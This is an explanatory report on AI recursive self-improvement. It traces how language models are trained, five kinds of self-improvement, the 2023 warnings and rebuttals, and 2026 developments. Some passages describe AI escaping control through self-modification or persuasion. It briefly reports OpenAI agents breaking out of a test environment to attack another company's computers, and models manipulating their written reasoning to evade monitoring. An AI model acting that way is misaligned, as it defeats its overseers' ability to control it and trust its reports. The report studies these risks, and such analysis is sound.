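# AI self-improvement as a safety concern: the warnings of 2023, the arguments behind them and the evidence

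## What self-improvement means for an AI model

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI system makes itself, or the system that replaces it, more capable. In recursive self-improvement, each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. Hall (2007) recounts in *Self-improving AI* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI research its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. Attempts over the next half century to build a program that could keep improving itself failed.

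Self-improving AI became a widely known concern in 2023, when some of the best-known AI researchers warned that it might escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CBS News that AI systems might do so "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". The chatbots of 2023 had little source code to edit, and almost none of their ability lay in it, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests a program editing its own source file.

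### How developers made a language model in 2023

A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. By 2023 most companies no longer published how they trained their best models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, still did, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how the company made a family of large language models.

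Engineers begin with an architecture, which specifies the calculations the network performs and their order. Llama 2 uses the usual architecture, the transformer. The architecture does not set the values of the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does with a given text. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights.

Training sets the values of a model's weights. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens the first stage, pretraining, to autocomplete. The training code feeds the network a text one word at a time, and the network estimates which word will come next. The code then adjusts the weights slightly so that the word that came next gets a higher probability in similar contexts. Meta ran this procedure on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training the largest model took 1.7 million processor-hours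 on Nvidia A100s, equivalent to almost 200 years on a single processor. Researchers call such processing power compute.

*Intro to Large Language Models* (lktuan, 2024) summarises a November 2023 talk in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the largest Llama 2 model as two files. One holds the weights, which are 70 billion numbers stored at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. The other holds the code that runs the network, which can be written in about 500 lines of C.

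Engineers at Meta did not write the contents of the big file by hand, for example by typing in rules of French grammar or a method for long division. Better design doesn't explain most of the progress between models either. Bowman points out that OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-3 hardly differ in design, yet the first could not generally produce coherent text and GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks. GPT-3 had more data, more weights and roughly 20,000 times as much compute. In the CBS interview, Hinton said that people wrote the learning algorithm, which then produced the networks from data, and he compared this to designing the principle of evolution.

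A freshly pretrained model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it, so developers train it further, a step called fine-tuning. Meta first collected 27,540 examples of good answers. It then had people compare pairs of answers more than a million times, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Meta used the reward model's scores to adjust the chatbot's weights further over five successive versions.

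The last ingredient is the scaffold, ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call it the harness in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They include in it the standing instructions, the stored notes, the code that passes the model's requests to other programs, and the rules for when to stop. They use "agent" for a model running in a loop with tools and memory, but not for one that answers once and stops.

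### What a model's "own code" could be

A model that set out to modify itself would thus have several quite different things to modify.

The 500 lines of code that run the network contain none of its knowledge. Improving them might make answers faster or cheaper to produce, but the answers would be much the same. The knowledge is in the weights, but an editor can't read 70 billion numbers and see what they mean. Bowman wrote in April 2023 that no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model uses when it produces an output. Developers change weights by training, and a model would in practice have to do the same. It would need data, training code, processors and a way to tell whether the result was better.

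Architecture and training code are ordinary text that language models can write. An edit to either takes effect only when someone trains a new network, so it does not change the model that made it. For a model like the largest Llama 2, that training would take another 1.7 million processor-hours. Only the scaffold is both readable and quick to change. A model with permission to edit it can rewrite its own instructions or add a tool, and the next run will use them.

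Researchers disagree about how much a system can improve by rewriting its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as frozen weights plus a scaffold of code and prompts that can change. On this account, the frozen weights plausibly set an ultimate ceiling, and unlimited improvement would require changes to the weights or the architecture, and also to the tests. *SIA* (2026) gives some evidence for a ceiling. In the systems it surveys, rewritten scaffolds mostly fix software housekeeping, such as how to read an output or when to retry, and rarely yield specialist reasoning that the model could not have produced under some prompt. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) nonetheless counts a rewritten scaffold as genuine self-design, provided that it materially changes how the model is used.

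These positions conflict less than they seem to. A system may have a ceiling that is far above what it does today, and nobody knows in advance where that ceiling is. *Audit the Scaffold* itself warns against taking frozen weights as proof that a system will level off, since what the scaffold can reach may keep growing.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as improvement. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which is whatever measures "better", such as a set of tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. This causes little trouble for a program with a single job, but Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a general-purpose system may gain in one area and lose in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better at all. Meta saw this on a small scale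 when the third fine-tuned version of its chatbot improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines.

### Five kinds of self-improvement

Researchers classify self-improving systems by several criteria. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) starts with whether the model or the scaffold changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) looks at whether a change lasts and whether it affects later updates. Chen and colleagues also consider who validates changes: a person who reviews each one, a person who audits the results of an automatic test, or nobody. These criteria all matter for safety. For example, a change is more worrying if every later system inherits it than if it is temporary, and more worrying if people never see it than if they approve it.

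In one form of self-improvement, a model revises its own answer. For example, it writes a program, a test fails, and it uses the error message to try again. The choice between the old and new versions may depend on the test, the user or the model's own assessment. Chen and colleagues credit two papers of 2023, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, with establishing this loop of drafting, criticising and revising. They also cite work showing that using compute for revision and search can help more than using the same amount for a larger model. But because only the output changes, the benefit ends with the task, and if the model is given the same problem the next day, it starts from the same place.

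*Rewriting the prompt or the scaffold.* This kind of change outlasts the task because it is saved in a file that the next run will load. The clearest example of the period is *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), which took a program that uses a language model to improve other code and applied the program to itself. An automatic score typically determines which version is kept, though people choose the score. Whether the next improvement gets easier depends on which part of the scaffold has changed. A better procedure for proposing and testing edits helps with every later edit, whereas a better tool for reading spreadsheets helps only with spreadsheets. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* reserves the label "recursive development" for changes of the first kind. *STOP* describes its own result as inspired by recursive self-improvement but not completely an instance of it,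 because the underlying model stayed the same.

*Training a model on its own output* changes its weights, so the effect persists in every copy of the new version. Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero had already learned from games against themselves. Meta did something related with Llama 2. For each prompt, the latest version produced several answers, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the network further on the highest-scoring ones. The improved network then produced better answers to choose from in the next round. This feedback loop still needed people, because the reward model becomes less accurate as the chatbot's answers drift away from those it was trained to score. Meta therefore collected new human comparisons in weekly batches as the chatbot changed.

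Models can help people build the next model by writing training code, preparing data, running experiments or grading results. The current model does not change, but the next one has a lasting gain. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that this had been going on for years, with each generation of models writing code for the systems that create the next. By September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. People can still stop the process at each generation as long as they choose the research goals and decide which model to train and release. The next improvement gets easier to the extent that the new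 model is a better helper than the old one.

One kind of self-improvement is an AI system building its successor with no human help. The system would choose the research questions, design the new model, obtain the data and compute, run the training, judge the result and replace itself with the new model. The successor would then do the same. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this kind and adds, "We are not there yet." Scribner (2026) came to the same conclusion that September in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios.

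Other companies use the term more loosely. The Associated Press reports that some apply it whenever AI contributes to the making of models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in 2026 that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on all the facts about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun there.

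### When self-improvement becomes recursive

Anthropic's definition is based on autonomy, meaning who does the work, while an older definition is based on whether gains lead to further gains. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of software that changes itself. Self-modification alters code without making it more capable, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes the software better at its job but soon brings diminishing returns, once the software has found the easy gains. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", so that each version improves on the last one's ability to produce new versions.

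Autonomy and compounding can each occur without the other. A system might build its successors without human help, yet each successor might be no better at the work than its predecessor. Progress could also compound in a laboratory full of human researchers if every model made them more productive. An intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI ability, depends above all on compounding, while the loss of human control has more to do with autonomy. Much public argument about "recursive self-improvement" fails to distinguish the two.

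*Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explains compounding with a parable about money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond that pays $500 a year and believes he has discovered compound interest. His total earnings after *t* years have only risen from 100,000 × *t* dollars to 100,500 × *t*, a slightly steeper straight line. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding after *t* years would be 100,000 × 1.04^*t* dollars. It would reach about $711,000 after fifty years, growing by more each year than the year before.

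Yudkowsky draws a practical test from this, which is to add resources from outside and see whether the later *rate* of gain goes up. An extra $10,000 raises every later year's income for the man who reinvests, but changes nothing in the long run for the man who has one bond and spends everything else. The equivalent for AI would be to give a research team a much better model and measure how much faster the team then produced the next one.

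A system may hand its improvement procedure to its successors and still fail this test. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when an inherited change controls a later round of improvement. It is effective when that change yields better successors on a comparable budget, as judged by an independent assessment. Structural recursion is easy to program, and STOP had it in 2023. Evidence of effective recursion is much scarcer. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which restates Yampolskiy's levels, found that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strongest level by July 2026.

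### Neighbouring ideas and hard cases

Self-replication is a different ability from self-improvement, and a system can have either one without the other. A model that copied its weights to another computer would create a second system with the same abilities as the first. Computer viruses likewise spread without getting better. The two ideas do share a history. Hall notes that the mathematician John von Neumann came to study self-replicating machines through a search for machines that could improve themselves without limit. Copying can also help with improvement indirectly, since a thousand copies can run a thousand experiments.

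Learning within a conversation does not count as self-improvement either. A model shown three examples of a new task may manage the fourth, an ability called few-shot learning, which GPT-3's developers appear to have discovered only after training it. But the model's weights do not change, and it starts the next conversation without what it learned. It is different if the scaffold saves a note for later use, because the note is a lasting change to the scaffold, however small.

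People have also always used their existing tools to build better ones. Yampolskiy describes human programmers with steadily better software as a kind of "indirect" loop, but he doesn't call it self-improvement because the programmers themselves stay the same. A language model used in AI research differs from a better keyboard because it is the same sort of thing as the product, so the tool itself improves when the research goes well.

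Four cases put some pressure on these definitions.

A compiler is a program that translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor, and a good one also makes the resulting program run faster. A compiler can also process its own code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first pass makes the compiler 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more there is no further gain. The gains run out because the compiler runs faster but still optimises code in the same way. This is lasting self-improvement without recursion, which Yudkowsky compares to buying a single bond.

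Whether a code assistant contributes to AI self-improvement depends on what the programmer is building. An assistant that helps with a shop's website does not contribute, but one that helps with the training code for its next version is helping people to build its successor, even if it supplies only a few lines. Yudkowsky's test of how much that help matters is to take the assistant away and see how much the research slows down. The share of code that an AI system writes is not enough to answer this, because writing code may not be what limits the pace of research. In 2026, many of the critics covered in *RSI Is the New AGI* made the related point that agents that carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the entire effort.

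Suppose next that a model designs a better chip. For Yampolskiy, engineering a faster type of memory could count as recursive improvement, but buying more hardware does not, because a system with more memory is no better at improving itself. Hall cautions that a faster machine may not be able to learn anything that a slower one could not learn in time. The chip provides more compute, which allows more attempts at each problem and more training for the next model, but it leaves the current model's weights unchanged.

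Yudkowsky doubted that such loops had been strong in the past. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had had to use ten-year-old computers, chips would have taken perhaps nineteen months to double in power instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link more of them together, at a cost the company would hardly notice. Neither had data from Intel. The more durable part of the argument is that faster chips do not make a human engineer think faster, whereas an AI system that designs chips also runs on them, so a better chip speeds up the designer too, once a factory has made it.

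The word "self" is hardest to apply when a model trains a different model. Meta used answers from its 70-billion-weight chatbot to train smaller ones. This was not self-improvement, because the smaller models did not replace the larger one. It would have been if one of them had surpassed the larger model and taken over its work, including training the next model, even if the original's weights had never changed. Yampolskiy anticipated this difficulty, noting that a system that improves itself recursively may replace most of its own code, which makes it hard to say what the "self" is. It is simpler to define the self by the role a system fills than by its particular code or weights. Under that definition, a line of systems has improved itself when one of them produces a better replacement for itself.

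The table compares the five kinds.

| Kind of self-improvement | What changes | Does the change last? | Who decides to keep it? | Does it make the next improvement easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising an answer | One output | No, it ends with the task | The model, an automatic test or the user | No |
| Rewriting the prompt or scaffold | Instructions, tools, memory and code around the model | Yes, for as long as the files remain in use | Usually an automatic score that people chose | Sometimes, if the change improves the procedure for making changes; fixed weights may set a ceiling |
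| Training on its own output | The model's weights | Yes, in every copy of the new version | A reward model, a checker or the rules of a game, which people set up | Partly, since better outputs make better training material; the quality of the judge sets a limit |
| Helping people build the next model | The successor's code, data, design or compute | Yes, in the successor | People | Yes, to the extent that the successor is a better helper |
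| Building a successor with no human help | Potentially everything, including the goals of the research | Yes, in the successor and those after it | The AI system | Yes, if each successor is better at building the next |

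## What the warnings of 2023 said

The two best-known warnings of 2023, an open letter asking for a pause and a one-sentence statement about extinction, contain nothing about self-improvement. Researchers who did raise it usually gave it a sentence or two within a longer argument, and they meant different things by it. Hinton worried that a system might rewrite itself to escape control. Others thought AI might advance too fast for people to manage, or that machines smarter than people would build even smarter ones.

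### The statements, from February to October

OpenAI raised the subject before most of its critics did. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after it released ChatGPT, the company described its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Most of the post argues for releasing stronger models step by step, so that people and institutions have time to adjust. Near the end, OpenAI wrote that an AGI "capable enough to accelerate its own progress" might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, in which case people might not have that time. It expected the last stages to go fast even if the first ones did not. OpenAI thought a slower "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical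 moments.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They quoted a sentence from OpenAI's February post about independent review and limits on the growth of compute, and replied that the time for both had come. They did not quote the post's lines about AGI accelerating its own progress. Their phrase "out-of-control race" describes competition between laboratories. They came closest to discussing self-improvement when they asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but they did not discuss how such minds would come about.

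Yudkowsky answered the letter in *TIME* magazine at the end of March. He thought a six-month pause was far too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, because he expected a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone. He had been writing about recursive self-improvement for well over a decade, but this argument did not depend on it, since by his reasoning a superhuman AI would be just as deadly if people built it directly.

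Hinton left Google at the start of May. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. Two days after his departure became front-page news, he spoke at an MIT Technology Review conference. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that his "big worry" was that someone would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a larger one. Such a system would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. Hinton also pointed out that copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns, which people can't do. He mentioned code only briefly, saying that researchers were working on guardrails but that "smart things can outsmart us" and an AI system might learn to write and run programs itself.

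Later that month, Yoshua Bengio set out his reasoning more formally in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His summary begins by stating that highly dangerous systems beyond human control "do not currently exist". His argument starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine could have human-level intelligence. He then argues that a computer able to learn as well as a person would overtake people, partly because it could copy itself onto many other computers and pool what the copies learned. AI systems would then become more intelligent at a faster rate. Such a system would be "potentially rogue" if it pursued its own goals and those goals did not fully include human well-being.

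Bengio describes several ways a rogue AI might arise, none of which requires the system to rewrite itself. A person might build it deliberately to do harm. A company or an army might give a system an innocent goal, and the system might adopt a harmful subgoal in pursuing it. Competition might also favour ever more autonomous systems until one of them put its own survival first.

Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went much further in *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, an opinion article in Scientific American from the same month. Hunt expected rapid progress in chatbots to lead soon to AGI, which "will be able to improve itself with no human intervention". Hunt thought this might be only a few years away, and that it "could in fact already be here now". People would then have no way of knowing what the AI would do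 or how to control it, Hunt argued. Hunt's model for the process was AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human or machine after only nine hours of playing against itself.

The comparison with AlphaZero is weaker than it looks. The rules of chess determine who has won each game, so AlphaZero had a perfect measure of success that took almost no computation. Somebody trying to design a better language model has no such measure. AlphaZero also became better at chess without becoming any better at designing programs that learn.

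Whether Hunt and Bengio contradict each other depends on how self-improvement is defined. Small loops of self-improvement existed in the spring of 2023, such as a model that criticises its own draft and tries again. But Hunt also claimed that people could no longer control the result, and named no system of which that was true. On this point, Bengio's description of 2023 was the accurate one.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 22-word statement. It called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, whether through self-improvement or anything else. That presumably made it easier for people with different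 fears to sign, but it also means that nobody can cite the signatures as support for a particular scenario.

In June, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that superhuman AI is a special case among technologies, because people have never built anything smarter than themselves "which could itself create even smarter versions of itself". He was particularly worried about speed, because society would have a chance to adapt if the intelligence of AI systems grew slowly, but the danger of accidents would increase greatly if it grew too quickly.

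He also invited readers to work out the overall risk for themselves from four probabilities:

- *P*(A): within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- *P*(B): if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- *P*(C): if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *P*(D): existing defences will protect people anyway.

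The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × [1 − *P*(D)].

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A reader who set all four probabilities to one half would get 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. None of the four statements requires an AI system to improve itself. Self-improvement could make A more likely by bringing the date forward, and D less likely by leaving less time to prepare, but someone who thought self-improvement was impossible could still get a high number.

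Hinton made the remark about self-modifying code that opens this report in an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 8 October. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked what it would mean for systems to write their own code and execute it autonomously. "That's a serious worry, right?" Hinton said, adding that this was one way systems might escape control. He did not claim that any system had done so. When Pelley later asked about a takeover, Hinton called it a possibility but said, "I'm not saying it will happen."

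News reports differed in how near they made the danger seem. CBS News put Hinton's remark directly after the observation that AI systems were already writing code, while Fortune (2023) wrote that systems might "eventually" be able to modify themselves. Both were fair, because models wrote a good deal of code in 2023, but Hinton was talking about what they might later do with this ability.

Later that month Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other researchers, among them the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a short consensus paper. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) observed that progress in AI "enables faster progress". Developers were already using AI assistants to automate some programming, data collection and chip design, which helped them improve AI systems further. The researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop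 at human level, and thought people should take seriously the possibility that general-purpose AI would outperform them in many critical fields within that decade or the next. On loss of control, they described systems that might win people's trust, acquire money or copy themselves across servers as computer worms do, but did not mention systems that rewrite their own code.

### Three different claims

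Only Hinton described a system that escapes by rewriting itself, and he didn't say how it would work. A chatbot of 2023 would have had to start a training run on somebody's processors or edit its own scaffold, and the people in charge of those computers could in principle have noticed and stopped it. Self-modification might make a system more capable, but it doesn't explain why nobody would intervene. Hinton addressed this when Pelley next asked about simply turning the systems off. He expected them to be very good at persuading people, since they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. His account of the escape therefore depends at least as much on manipulation as on self-modification.

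The warning that progress could become too fast to manage does not depend on an AI escaping or acting autonomously. In the scenario that most concerned Bengio, a person finds a better algorithm, and running it with the enormous data and compute already available produces a sudden jump in intelligence. The developers would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". OpenAI's February post describes a similar difficulty, but there the AGI itself speeds up the research.

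In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines smarter than people would build still smarter machines. Bengio and Hunt repeated the idea in 2023 as a forecast. *Managing AI Risks* gave the only version that concerned existing systems and included examples. This version was modest, because people still chose the research and did most of it. It was also the easiest to check, since a company can measure how much of its AI research is done by AI systems.

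The table sorts the statements that touched on self-improvement in some way.

| Statement | Escape by rewriting itself | Progress too fast to manage | Machines build smarter machines | Existing systems or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | No | Yes | Yes, as an AGI that speeds up its own progress | Forecast |
| Hinton at MIT, May | Partly: AI might write and run programs | No | No | Forecast |
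| Bengio on rogue AIs, May | No | Partly: copies could pool what they learn | No | Forecast |
| Hunt, May | No | Yes | Yes | Forecast, though it "could" already have happened |
| Bengio's FAQ, June | No | Yes | Yes | Forecast |
| Hinton on CBS, October | Yes | No | No | Forecast |
| Bengio and colleagues, October | No | Yes | Yes, by helping human developers | Both |

### What the sceptics answered

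Aidan Gomez helped invent the transformer in 2017 and by 2023 ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. He found the warnings "detached from the reality" of what the models could do (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). The models often made things up, and nobody had explained how a program that predicts text would get hold of nuclear weapons and cause an extinction. Gomez thought such talk did harm by getting in the way of practical policy. The same complaint applies to self-improvement, because saying that an AI might modify its own code does not describe a mechanism until someone specifies which code, on whose computers and with what result.

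Bengio conceded much of this. In the FAQ he agreed that AI systems still lacked fundamental pieces, and wrote that his concern did not assume that bigger models would be enough. But he had recently shortened his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. Companies were spending billions of dollars to find the missing pieces, and he asked what would happen if they succeeded within a few years. He also distinguished unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones, and thought that if a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, the sensible response is to work on the details.

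Gomez was right about the models of 2023, and Bengio did not dispute it. They disagreed over whether to prepare for systems that did not exist yet, and on that question Gomez's position now looks weaker. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents had not improved themselves, so the incident is not evidence for an intelligence explosion. But it no longer takes an extraordinary leap of imagination to suppose that a language model with tools might do serious things that its developers did not intend.

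LeCun, then at Meta, was the most prominent sceptic. In 2023 he argued that language models could not plan or reason well enough to be close to superhuman intelligence. He also thought that the wish to dominate others comes from human evolution, not from intelligence. In his view, engineers would choose the objectives of future systems and would not build a design that turned out to be unsafe. A system that improved itself a thousandfold while keeping a harmless objective would then be a very good tool. This makes his case stronger than Gomez's, because it would still hold if AI became far more capable.

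Bengio's FAQ answers the same arguments. He replies that a system does not need an instinct to seek survival or power, because both are useful for achieving almost any other goal, as is becoming smarter. To the argument that people would not build unsafe machines, he replies that people have taken such risks before. In 1945 the physicists of the Manhattan Project went ahead with the first atomic test without being certain that it would not ignite the atmosphere. His first reply shows that LeCun's harmless objective might be hard to specify, not that specifying it is impossible. Bengio thought people could build a safe superhuman AI if it only answered questions and had no goals. He doubted that everyone would stop there, because turning such a system into an agent takes little work, as the hobbyist program Auto-GPT had shown with ChatGPT.

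Other critics objected to the focus on future dangers. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press that Hinton was "skipping over" discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something farther off. She was also upset that he had kept silent while he held a senior position at Google, especially after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models before they became popular products. Critics like Mitchell feared that excitement over hypothetical machines would distract governments from existing products, which almost nobody regulated.

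Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. In a thread quoted in Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, he called this "yes/and" and not "either/or". Bengio compared focusing only on present harms to ignoring future rises in sea level because climate change already causes droughts. He believed that the publicity about extinction had done more to speed up regulation, including regulation of present harms, than any earlier effort. *Managing AI Risks* likewise treats present harms and future risks as problems with shared causes and solutions.

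These replies show that a government can deal with both kinds of harm, but not that governments did. Political attention is limited even when the problems are compatible. The replies also don't answer Mitchell's complaint about who had spoken up and when.

Some critics accepted the conclusion but rejected the reasoning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims about their products, annotated the CBS transcript line by line. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he judged Hinton "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake".

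### From warnings to company rules

In July 2023 seven American AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release and let outsiders take part. The tests would cover whether a model could copy itself, but not whether it could improve itself. *Managing AI Risks* also left out self-improvement when it called for regulators to test for self-replication, hacking and help with making pandemic germs. Copying is easier to test for than self-improvement, since an evaluator can put a model on one computer and see whether it installs itself on another.

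*Managing AI Risks* also asked companies to make "if-then commitments", stating in advance what they would do if a model turned out to have a certain ability. Anthropic had published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. It defined a series of safety levels and required stricter security and safeguards at each one. Early signs of autonomy were enough to move a model up a level, and Anthropic planned to look for them by testing whether a model could replicate and adapt without help.

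OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a draft in December, directly addressed self-improvement under model autonomy, one of its four categories of risk. A model would reach the highest level, "critical", if it could carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI gave the possibility of an intelligence explosion as its reason. If safeguards could not bring a model below the critical level, the company would not develop it further.

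This form of the worry was more useful than the one on television because researchers could test it. Instead of picturing a program editing its own code, OpenAI asked whether an actual model could do the researchers' job. But the company had also written the threshold, would run the tests and could change the policy. *Managing AI Risks* called for such commitments only to "bridge the time" until governments had their own rules. It said governments should be ready to require licences for the most capable future systems and to halt their development.

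### The warnings of September 2026

Three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for making the company rules compulsory. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes turning frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Pachocki dates his own alarm to the middle of 2023, when an internal project convinced him that OpenAI could greatly improve "reasoning models", which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. He and a colleague spent the night at the office, wondering how to alert people. The public debate that summer took place without knowledge of this project, which was one of the more important pieces of evidence.

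Pachocki now has "a strong expectation" that progress can continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He bases this on internal results that the essay does not describe, but OpenAI published some figures alongside the essay. Kahn reports that by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of the company's human researchers. People still set the priorities and judged the results. When an agent succeeded at a task of four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once. OpenAI hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

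The essay also contains a worry that hardly anyone could have had in 2023. OpenAI checks whether a reasoning model behaves as intended mainly by monitoring its written reasoning. Pachocki writes that this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

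This is in tension with OpenAI's pursuit of recursive self-improvement in its research. Pachocki defends that pursuit as the only way to remain at the frontier, but says this does not make acceleration the right choice for the whole field. His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. Kahn finds this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument has some merit, since defenders with weak tools would be worse off. But every company can use it to justify going ahead, which is why Pachocki also wants shared limits.

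Pachocki also co-wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a white paper with 22 authors that appeared on 28 September. Hinton and Bengio signed it too, as did Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. No leader of Meta had signed the extinction statement of 2023, but Dawn Song, by then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, co-wrote the white paper, as Jeong (2026) reports for the South Korean news site iNews24.

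Hinton and his co-authors could cite programming assistants in 2023, and in 2026 they had figures from AI companies. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude had risen from 1% to 26% in five months. AI systems wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in May 2026, up from a single-digit percentage in January 2025. At OpenAI, AI systems routinely completed research tasks that would take employees days.

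The paper then estimates what full automation might do. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The effect depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement can lead to a faster one. Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the paper's central estimates as roughly 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If returns like these continued after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

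The rise from 1% to 26% in the company figures shows that automation is going quickly, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. That depends on whether the remaining 74% delays the rest of the work. The calculation's estimate of five weeks assumes complete automation and uses returns that researchers measured while people were still doing the work.

The white paper describes an intelligence explosion as far from certain and lists things that could prevent one. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, mentions shortages of compute, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and training runs that take a long time. Neither Hunt's 2023 article nor Hinton's interview contains such a list. In October 2026, Hinton said that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe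 one might happen soon.

The proposed remedies have changed along with the evidence. The pause letter called for a stop to all training above the level of GPT-4, whatever the models were for. The white paper calls for companies to report how far they have automated their own research, and for regulators to station inspectors inside them. It also calls for governments to have a way to slow or pause that automation if a company fails to meet safety standards.

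## The argument that machines designing machines would cause an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument behind the 2026 white paper in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about the brain and an early neural network. On the last page of text, Good remarks that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could be "put to work designing an even better machine". An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

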